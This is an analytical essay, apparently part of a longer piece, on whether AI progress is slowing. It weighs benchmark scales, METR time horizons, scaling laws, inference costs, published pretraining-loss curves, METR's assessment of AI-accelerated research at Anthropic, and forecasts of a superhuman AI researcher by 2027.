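Judging whether progress is slowing means comparing the sizes of improvements, which requires a scale where equal distances represent equal improvements, just as a one-degree difference is the same anywhere on a Celsius thermometer. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for general capability. Test scores can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. Stretching one part of the scale and squeezing another can turn a slowdown into a speed-up without changing the models' ranking. Even a scale that perfectly measured skill at answering mathematics questions would not measure skill at mathematics. He would rather argue about particular effects measured in their own units, such as unemployment or the number of security incidents.

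His objection has limits. If new models stopped beating old ones on tests with room to improve, progress would look flat on every scale. A distortion in the scale also appears when models reach a particular level of ability, whereas a real change of pace happens at a particular date. If the scale caused the apparent 2024 speed-up, companies a year behind should have shown it a year later, when their models reached the same level.

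The best reply to Lewis is that if several imperfect measures show the same change of pace and their flaws differ, their agreement is good evidence of that change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) combined benchmark scores with internal evidence from the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate was that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times.

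Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how independent the pieces of evidence are, but they can check the graph of AECI, Anthropic's benchmark index. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew it with different selections of models and found that the data also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR had estimated 1.9 times from the same index.

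Agreement between measures is weaker evidence when they share a flaw, and Lewis thinks the ECI and the time horizon do. METR's test set combines very short coding actions with longer tasks. The longer tasks require many successful steps in a row, so they separate models more sharply. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 95% to 99%, its success rate on a 50-step task rises from 8% to about 60%. Moving from the short tasks to the long ones could therefore make progress appear to speed up, much as the newer benchmarks could in the ECI. Pretraining loss, which METR found to be falling faster since early 2026, is a more independent check because it doesn't depend on the choice of tasks.

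### METR's update of 20 November 2026

METR responded to saturation with a task set that has longer, more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment and colleagues used in their November update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

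That is a doubling time of about 110 days, which falls between METR's January estimates for the periods since 2024 and since 2023. The longer tasks therefore gave no sign that the saturated set had hidden a flattening.

Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. Reinforcement learning is harder to use on such tasks because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the evaluations. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

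Still, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The count of useful evaluations is zero, which suggests no progress, while the ratings show a clear improvement. But the ratings only rank models, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to stay hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work, and welcomed the move towards testing it.

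### Benchmark horizons and work inside AI companies

The day after METR's update, Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who predicted the solar power boom early, published his comparison of benchmark forecasts with real work. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) had already questioned the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself.

His new evidence was data that OpenAI and Google had released on how their own staff use AI. He took each company's internal horizon from this data, which is the length of real research task, in human working time, that its AI completes with 80% success. To compare this with benchmarks, he converted ECI scores into METR-style time horizons, also at 80%. He also made a comparison with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research.

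| Estimate at 80% success | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Converted from the ECI scores of matched models | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Converted from the ECI for the leading models on 1 September 2026 | 133 | 177 |

The bottom row corresponds to a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam blames the gap on benchmarks needing tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, which excludes much of the mess of real work.

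The matched ratios are a better guide to that problem because the larger ratios in the bottom row also include a factor of about four from the difference between the leading models and those in the companies' data.

The ratio also depends on the success rate. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which is Naam's source for the company, reports that agents working on their own completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. OpenAI's horizon at 50% success is therefore probably near two to four hours. METR reportedly found a horizon of a working week for GPT-6 Astra, which is roughly 10 to 20 times as long, far less than 133 times.

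The time horizon also depends on whether tasks completed with human help count as successes. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed had needed a human to step in.

Naam addresses the objections that the ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some real tasks may be impossible. Errors in the benchmark horizons alone are unlikely to explain a ratio of 33. The systematic error ErnestScribbler considered, a factor of 2.3, is far too small, and counting people's failed attempts would widen the gap by raising METR's horizons by 28–47%. A lead by Anthropic could not explain the matched ratios, because those ratios don't rely on Anthropic's models. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because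 the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

Impossible tasks are a more serious problem, because an 80% horizon is very sensitive to them. Suppose a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon when every task is possible. If 15% of tasks of every length are impossible, the model must succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Under METR's formula, its 80% horizon is then five times shorter than it would be if every task were possible. If 20% are impossible, a model must complete every possible task of a given length to reach 80% at that length.

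The two sides may also measure human time differently. METR describes its two-hour tasks as work that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer with little knowledge of the project. Lewis notes that on tasks from maintaining METR's own code, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as the outsiders who normally provide the human times. If OpenAI and Google count the hours their own researchers would need, a similar difference could explain much of the gap. Combined with a factor of five from impossible tasks, a factor of ten would exceed the matched ratios, though both numbers are illustrative and were not measured on the companies' tasks.

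How the gap changes over time indicates whether it comes from a ceiling, a lag or a difference in the quantity measured. A lag would keep the ratio constant. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a ratio of 33 puts real work about 18 months behind the benchmarks. If real work had a lower ceiling, the ratio would grow as the internal horizon flattened.

Naam finds that the ratio of the benchmark horizon to OpenAI's internal horizon is growing, because the internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. This is the part of his case most relevant to an S-curve, but it covers only four months. Even if the internal horizon had not risen at all, the ratio would have grown only about 2.2 times, as much as the benchmark horizon would have grown in that period. A change in the work that researchers delegate could have raised the ratio by a similar amount. An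 earlier OpenAI report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), described agents taking on increasingly complex tasks and succeeding at them more often.

The size of the gap, as opposed to its growth, seems to come mostly from differences in what is measured. In OpenAI's data, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields at different absolute levels, and expects time horizons for economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A ratio of 33 is well within that range. To detect a ceiling, OpenAI or Google would have to track success on a fixed mix of real tasks for much longer than four months.

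## Diminishing returns to computing power

The diminishing-returns test is simplest to apply to computing power, or compute, because researchers have measured how much improvement it produces. Each extra unit produces less improvement than the one before, but that was also true during the years of fastest progress.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is an equation that predicts a model's pretraining loss from the resources used to train it. Researchers fit it to many training runs of different sizes. For compute, the usual form is

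L = E + a·C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b are fitted constants. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be certain of the next word in a novel they haven't read. The remainder, a·C^(−b), is the reducible loss. It follows a power law, so multiplying the compute by a fixed factor always multiplies the reducible loss by another fixed factor.

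Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known early scaling laws in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Their exponent b for compute was about 0.05. At that value, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the reducible loss (1 − 10^(−0.05)), and halving it takes about a million times the compute (2^20).

They fitted their law without the E term, although they noted that the loss would have to flatten before reaching zero. Leaving E out makes returns look worse, because all of the loss then counts as reducible. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind included E in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), and their constants imply an exponent of about 0.15.

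| Compute | Reducible loss left, exponent 0.05 | Reducible loss left, exponent 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100% | 100% |
| 10× | 89% | 71% |
| 100× | 79% | 50% |
| 1,000× | 71% | 35% |
| 1,000,000× | 50% | 13% |

Halving the reducible loss takes about a hundred times the compute under the newer exponent. That is far less than the million times implied by the older one, but still a large increase.

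Test scores can follow a similar pattern. In the analysis of AI-written programs mentioned earlier, CSET projected pass rates of 75% for a $100 million computing budget, 80% for a billion dollars and only 90% for a trillion. The returns are much steadier when measured by the failure rate, which falls from 25% to 20% to 10%. Each tenfold increase in the budget removes about a fifth of the remaining failures. By the time CSET published these projections, record pass rates had already exceeded them because users had found better ways to apply existing models.

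### A curve with no inflection point

If performance follows a power law in compute, each additional unit of compute yields a smaller gain than the last, right from the start. A power law has no inflection point, so diminishing returns alone can't show whether a trend is early or late. OpenAI could already have observed diminishing returns with GPT-2 in 2019.

Progress over time depends on how fast compute grows. If developers increase compute tenfold every two years and the exponent is 0.15, the reducible loss falls by 29% every two years for as long as they can pay for the growth. A plot of the logarithm of the reducible loss against time is then a straight line, even though a plot of the loss against compute shows rapidly diminishing returns.

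Performance worse than the established power law predicts would be better evidence of a late S-curve. A developer can test for this by fitting the law to small training runs, predicting the loss of a much larger run with the same recipe, and checking whether the actual loss is higher.

Kaplan and colleagues expected at least one of their scaling laws to fail by about 10^24 arithmetic operations, because beyond that point their law for compute contradicted their law for training data. They conjectured that models might by then have learned most of what is predictable in text, though they were highly uncertain where that point lay. GPT-4 probably used about twenty times as much compute and was a large improvement on earlier models. The contradiction arose because Kaplan and colleagues had recommended enlarging models much faster than their training data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the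 two should grow at about the same rate, which removed the contradiction.

A developer's results over several years are a poor test of the power law because model designs and training data keep changing. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the effect of these changes. They took one published model recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models with different combinations of the two. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, since losses are hard to compare between models trained on different data. Better data improved results as much as using 12 times the compute would have, and better model designs as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

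If those gains multiply, the 2025 recipe needed about 1/44 as much compute as the 2019 recipe. Improvements that large could easily hide a drop in the returns to compute itself. But the experiments used at most 10^19 operations, roughly a millionth of what GPT-4 is thought to have used, and the gains may differ for larger models.

### Small gains over many steps

Small gains in accuracy can matter greatly when a task has many steps. If every step must succeed, and each does so with probability p independently of the others, the chance of completing n steps is p^n. The number of steps a model can complete with 50% probability is therefore

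n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

which is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, 1 − p. At 99% accuracy per step, the model has an even chance of finishing 69 steps. At 99.9% it has an even chance of finishing 693. On a test of single steps this would be a gain of 0.9 percentage points, and a reader could easily mistake it for a plateau.

Sinha and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. To measure execution separately from planning and knowledge, they gave models a table that paired words with numbers, followed by a long sequence of words. At each step, the model had to look up a word's number and add it to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more steps, even when smaller ones were almost perfect on a single step. With reasoning, GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in one response, while the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed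 432.

Returns to compute still diminish despite this compounding. To complete twice as many steps, a model must halve its error rate per step. If the error rate fell in line with the reducible loss, at an exponent of 0.15, each doubling would take about a hundred times the compute. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, but developers did not increase their compute a hundredfold every seven months. Much of the growth must have come from other sources, such as better data, reasoning and training on long tasks.

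The steps are not really independent, either. Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were still in view, which they confirmed by inserting errors into the record of previous steps. Making models larger did not solve the problem, but training them to reason did. If accuracy is 99% for the first 30 steps and 98% afterwards, the chance of finishing 69 steps is 34%, compared with 50% if accuracy stays at 99%.

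Models can also correct their own mistakes, which the formula doesn't account for. A model that makes an error on 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten of those errors does as well as one with 99.9% accuracy per step. Better self-correction can therefore improve results on long tasks even if the model initially makes errors just as often.

METR's data do not fit the formula exactly. If the chance of failure per step were constant, the tasks a model completes 80% of the time should be about 32% as long as those it completes half the time. METR's 80% horizons are closer to 20% of its 50% horizons. Tasks that take people equally long probably differ in difficulty, so a model fails some short ones and completes some long ones.

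### Compute spent on each answer

Developers can also improve results by letting a finished model compute for longer on each answer, which is called inference scaling. They pay for training once and can spread that cost over every later use, but longer answers add to the cost of each use. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that recent gains have depended heavily on inference scaling. In his account, the costs of AI agents have also been rising exponentially, and the hourly costs of some models are already close to those of a person.

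If Ord is right, AI systems' time horizon on benchmarks could keep growing while the length of the tasks they can do affordably levels off. Few customers would pay more for an AI system than for a person who does the job equally well, so human wages would limit the price of AI work.

*Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, a post by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, disagrees. A reader of the post proposed checking whether inference costs double faster than the time horizon does. Longer tasks cost more whether a person or a machine does them. If the cost of a task rises only in proportion to its length, AI stays as cheap relative to human labour as before.

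Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months and the cost of a task at that horizon doubles every three months. After a year, the tasks are 8 times as long and cost 16 times as much, so AI has become twice as expensive relative to a person. If AI started at 5% of the human cost, it would match the human cost in a little over four years. If both doubled every four months, AI would stay at 5% of the human cost.

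Falling prices also weaken Ord's argument for a ceiling. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, if AI costs as much as a human for a task today, it would cost about 8% as much in a year. High inference costs would delay the use of a new ability by months or a year or two, unless prices stopped falling.

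It is hard to measure how much of the progress came from inference scaling. By Epoch AI's figures, the best ECI score rose by 14 points a year after reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. But Epoch AI points out that developers began using more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute per answer within the same few months. Reinforcement learning also teaches a model to use a long answer well, so part of the gain from longer answers depends on better training.

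### OpenAI's loss curve

Pretraining loss is useful because longer reasoning cannot improve it. Developers usually keep their loss figures secret, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), hoping to persuade developers to base shared safety limits on them. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's internal code, which the company had kept out of their training.

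The figures are log-perplexities, another name for loss. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next piece of text as a number of equally likely options. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, those three values correspond to about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1 options. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

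METR fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on the method, and METR's range is roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

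Before this, the loss had hardly moved for almost three years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 on this measure, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later stages of training. Judged by this curve, AI had clearly plateaued in 2025, even though time horizons were doubling every few months. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model whose loss was about as low as that of the much later GPT-5.5. Carlini had cited GPT-4.5 as possible evidence of a plateau, but its loss did improve with size.

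Under a standard scaling law, if compute grows by a steady percentage each year, the reducible loss also shrinks by a steady percentage, so the yearly falls get smaller. For the yearly fall to become seven times as large in 2026, OpenAI must have increased compute much faster, improved its recipe, or both.

The loss figures alone do not show how large that change was, because the irreducible loss on OpenAI's code is unknown. With an exponent of 0.15 and no irreducible loss, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 3 times the compute. If the irreducible loss is 0.5, it would take about 20 times, and if it is 0.6, about 80 times. Improvements to the recipe could replace some of that compute. For the same reason, the curve does not show how close OpenAI is to the irreducible loss. Pachocki's expectation of reaching 0.68 implies only that the irreducible loss is lower than that.

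The measurement may also be flawed. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into the pieces a model predicts, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one splits the same code into 10% fewer pieces, the average penalty per piece rises by 11% even if the total penalty is unchanged. Don't Worry About the Vase reports concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. If it did not, the curve would understate progress after GPT-4 and exaggerate the later break. Ord suspects that the whole curve's shape is an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this, but says OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample is small.

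### Catching up or speeding up

Pachocki thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, with AI contributing to the research. There is a more ordinary explanation for the break in 2026 than an early start to those advances.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. The break coincides with a model known internally as Spud, from around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements that its researchers had built up, and then used computing capacity that had grown in the meantime. The interval of five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 is long enough for another large training run, which outsiders usually estimate at three to four months.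 gw does not claim to be certain, but considers this the explanation that others have to beat.

On this account, the slow years and the fast months should be averaged together. METR's two slopes average about 0.05 a year from late 2022 to November 2026, less than a third of the recent rate. The loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog of improvements and spare capacity. If AI is instead making pretraining research permanently faster, the loss should keep falling at least as fast as it is now. Nine months of data are too few to tell which explanation is right.

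Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents it as a response to Pachocki. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR says this may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies used different test data, so their rates are not directly comparable.

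Anthropic's curve supports gw's account of why OpenAI's break was so sharp, but not the view that catching up explains everything, since Anthropic had no comparable stall and its loss still appears to have fallen faster. Neither curve shows any sign that pretraining is levelling off.

### Why other measures show no such break

If lower loss makes models more capable, we might expect a sevenfold change to show up in benchmark scores too. METR found no matching break in the ECI or in its own METR Capability Index. It did find a speed-up on Anthropic's benchmark index, but that began in October 2025, four months earlier and at another company.

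On 5 December, three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a short research note. According to Techkoll, they think models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and that getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. Models can write as much as they need on both indexes, so the indexes measure the two kinds of progress together. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in their use of long outputs until 2025 and more through pretraining in 2026, which could keep the combined trend fairly steady. METR published the note as a hypothesis, with less review than its full reports receive.

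OpenAI's o3 shows that a model can improve without a lower pretraining loss. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but a capability score of 149, compared with GPT-4o's 127. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. At the 6 points a year that Epoch AI found for models without reasoning, a 22-point gain would have taken more than three and a half years. Kaplan likewise considers loss a good predictor of a model's strength just after pretraining, but loss doesn't measure what the model learns from reinforcement learning.

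Reinforcement learning may also explain the later speed-up at Anthropic. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist compared the best ECI scores of individual companies and found that the pace of improvement roughly doubled once at OpenAI, in 2024 with the first reasoning models, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's increase to AI systems helping with its research, but nostalgebraist suggests that it may be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, reached a year later. In that case, the pace of the leading scores would have increased once, when OpenAI adopted the method, and Anthropic would have taken the lead because it was already improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company's increase.

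## Growing resources as a sign of a late curve

AI developers are using growing amounts of compute, research staff and money. Some sceptics treat this growth as a warning. If steady progress depends on exponential growth in these resources, it should slow when they stop growing. That inference is sound, but it doesn't show when progress will slow, because resources can keep growing exponentially for decades.

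### Research productivity and Moore's law

Bloom and colleagues, in the 2020 paper on whether ideas are getting harder to find, measure the problem with a simple ratio:

research productivity = growth rate / effective researchers

The growth rate is the yearly percentage improvement in whatever the research aims to improve. The number of effective researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker, so it includes spending on equipment. If twice as many effective researchers produce the same growth rate, research productivity has halved.

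The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This growth rate, about 35% a year compounded continuously, held from 1971 to 2014, while the number of effective researchers rose 18-fold. Research productivity, the growth rate divided by the number of effective researchers, therefore fell to an eighteenth, halving about every ten years. Yet the number of transistors on a chip rose roughly three million-fold over the period.

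At that average rate, research productivity had already halved by 1981. An observer who took this as a sign of a late curve would have been at least three decades too early. Whenever a growing workforce sustains a constant percentage growth rate, research productivity falls by definition, whether the trend is young or old.

The fall in research productivity also depends on measuring growth in percentages. Productivity rose more than 100,000-fold if it is measured as transistors added per researcher. Bloom and colleagues have good reason to use percentages, since economists measure growth that way, but ECI scores have no meaningful percentage growth to put into the formula.

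### How growth depends on research input

A standard model in growth economics explains how productivity can fall while growth stays steady:

g = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of the technology, g is its percentage growth rate, and R is the research input. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β sets how much harder progress becomes as A rises, and θ is a constant.

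Suppose first that research input grows at a steady rate n. More researchers raise the technology's growth rate g, while harder problems lower it, and the two effects balance when g equals (λ/β) · n. The ratio λ/β is the returns parameter r, the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of research input. For chips, r was about 5, because 35% annual growth took 6.8% more research input each year.

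If the research input stops growing, percentage growth falls because problems keep getting harder, but the technology keeps improving without ever reaching a ceiling. Starting from steady growth, the growth rate halves after 1/(λn) years. Taking λ as 1, growth would have halved after about 15 years if chip research had stopped expanding in 2014. If the inputs to AI research had been growing fourfold a year before they stopped growing, growth would halve after about nine months. A freeze would therefore show up in AI progress much sooner than it would have in Moore's law.

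In the third case, AI does the research, so research input rises in proportion to A and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). If r is above 1, growth accelerates because each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, growth slows. The table shows how long successive doublings take when the first takes a year and λ is 1.

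| Who does the research | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed human staff, r = 2 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| AI, r = 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| AI, r = 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| AI, r = 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

This feedback is the main way AI progress could avoid an S-curve in the next few years. A high r alone isn't enough. Chips had an r of about 5 without runaway progress, because a denser chip did not replace the engineers who designed the next one.

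The need for experiments also weakens the loop. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and the computing power is fixed, research input rises only with the square root of AI labour, so r must exceed 2 for growth to accelerate. Growth could also slow after a period of acceleration if the remaining improvements became much harder to find, because r would then fall.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) estimates that acceleration in AI progress sustains itself if the elasticity of research output to AI capability is above roughly 0.15. This elasticity, which is uncertain, measures how strongly research output responds when the models improve. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

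That is a higher bar than a 15% gain on the tasks people do with AI, because human labour is only part of what research requires. The paper describes its calibration as very rough, and the elasticity remains unknown.

### How fast the inputs are growing

Researchers often multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute. Efficiency here means how much less compute a newer method needs for the same result. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year and efficiency about threefold. The cost of the largest training runs was rising about 2.4-fold a year.

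If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. If training compute stopped growing, effective compute would at first still triple each year. Efficiency gains would then slow too, unless researchers found ways to learn more from experiments with the same computing power.

Developers seldom disclose compute figures, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, found no reliable estimates for recent models. Growth in OpenAI's largest training runs paused in 2025. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. Time horizons kept rising during the pause, and according to gw, OpenAI began scaling up pretraining again in 2026.

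The uncertainty about efficiency comes instead from differing estimates. Patel and Han measured a 44-fold gain between the 2019 and 2025 recipes, or about 1.9-fold a year, well below Epoch AI's threefold. The two estimates used different methods and model sizes, so the lower one is not evidence of a slowdown.

AI companies' revenue has been growing faster. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Much of this acceleration comes from the changing mix of companies. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose, even if neither company sped up. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can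 keep growing tenfold a year once it makes up most of the total.

Research work done by AI also uses resources. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers run up bills of up to $23,000 a day for coding agents. Agents that use this much computing power compete with training runs and experiments for chips, at least until prices fall.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI has begun to supply its own research input comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal records on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

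METR did not try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the access still exceeded METR's expectations. Internal release dates were especially useful because they put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

Anthropic also had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it redacted most of the key evidence on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most for an S-curve, and METR states that much of the key evidence had several plausible interpretations.

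METR estimates that the pace has doubled on well-specified tasks (range 1.3 to 3 times). Most but not all of the team agreed with this estimate. The public evidence for it is a 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's AECI index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses, such as those with different assumptions about how hard the test questions are, gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for the fall: the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

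METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Mythos Preview's jump might be temporary, because Anthropic might have used more compute on it than the trend would predict. METR's finding is evidence against that explanation for the whole year's acceleration, but it doesn't rule out that Anthropic put an unusually large share of steadily growing compute into one model.

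METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, while other factors probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. If the second researcher is right, part of the acceleration came from ordinary growth in resources and would fade if hiring slowed.

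*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is evidence against an imminent flattening, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though staff described early signs that this might change soon.

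A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examined Anthropic's own estimate from August. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators. METR thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, although it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

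### What a doubled pace would require

If AI accounts for most of the doubling, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Effective compute grows when training compute or efficiency increases, and only efficiency growth has sped up. If each normally supplies half of the growth, efficiency must improve three times as fast as usual for effective compute to grow twice as fast, or two and a half times as fast if efficiency normally supplies two thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

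Researchers also need computing power to test ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in efficiency, which gives a factor of four to nine.

In the last step, the resource-growth problem returns, because researchers working at twice the pace use up the easy improvements twice as fast. To hold that pace, research labour has to grow faster than before. The human workforce still grows at much the same rate, so AI has to supply the difference. Cotra estimates that after several months, the necessary speed-up in labour is about tenfold.

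Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal polls, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The match is weaker support than it looks, because Brinsa describes the polls as emoji votes on Slack, which METR treated as very loose evidence, and Cotra's figure depends heavily on assuming that labour and experiments matter equally.

On Cotra's reasoning, a constant speed-up from AI would not be enough to keep progress at its new pace. The models would have to keep making researchers even faster, or progress would slow while AI was still doing a great deal of the work.

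### The AI Futures Project's forecast

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published the most prominent forecast to build on it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts with the share of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, which is 80% of a doubling. On a multiplicative scale, that is a speed-up of 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%.

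They mainly forecast the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Forecast arrival |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste (judgement about what to try) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
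| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the extra research speed that each ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Keeping only simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

All the forecasters now think this system will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

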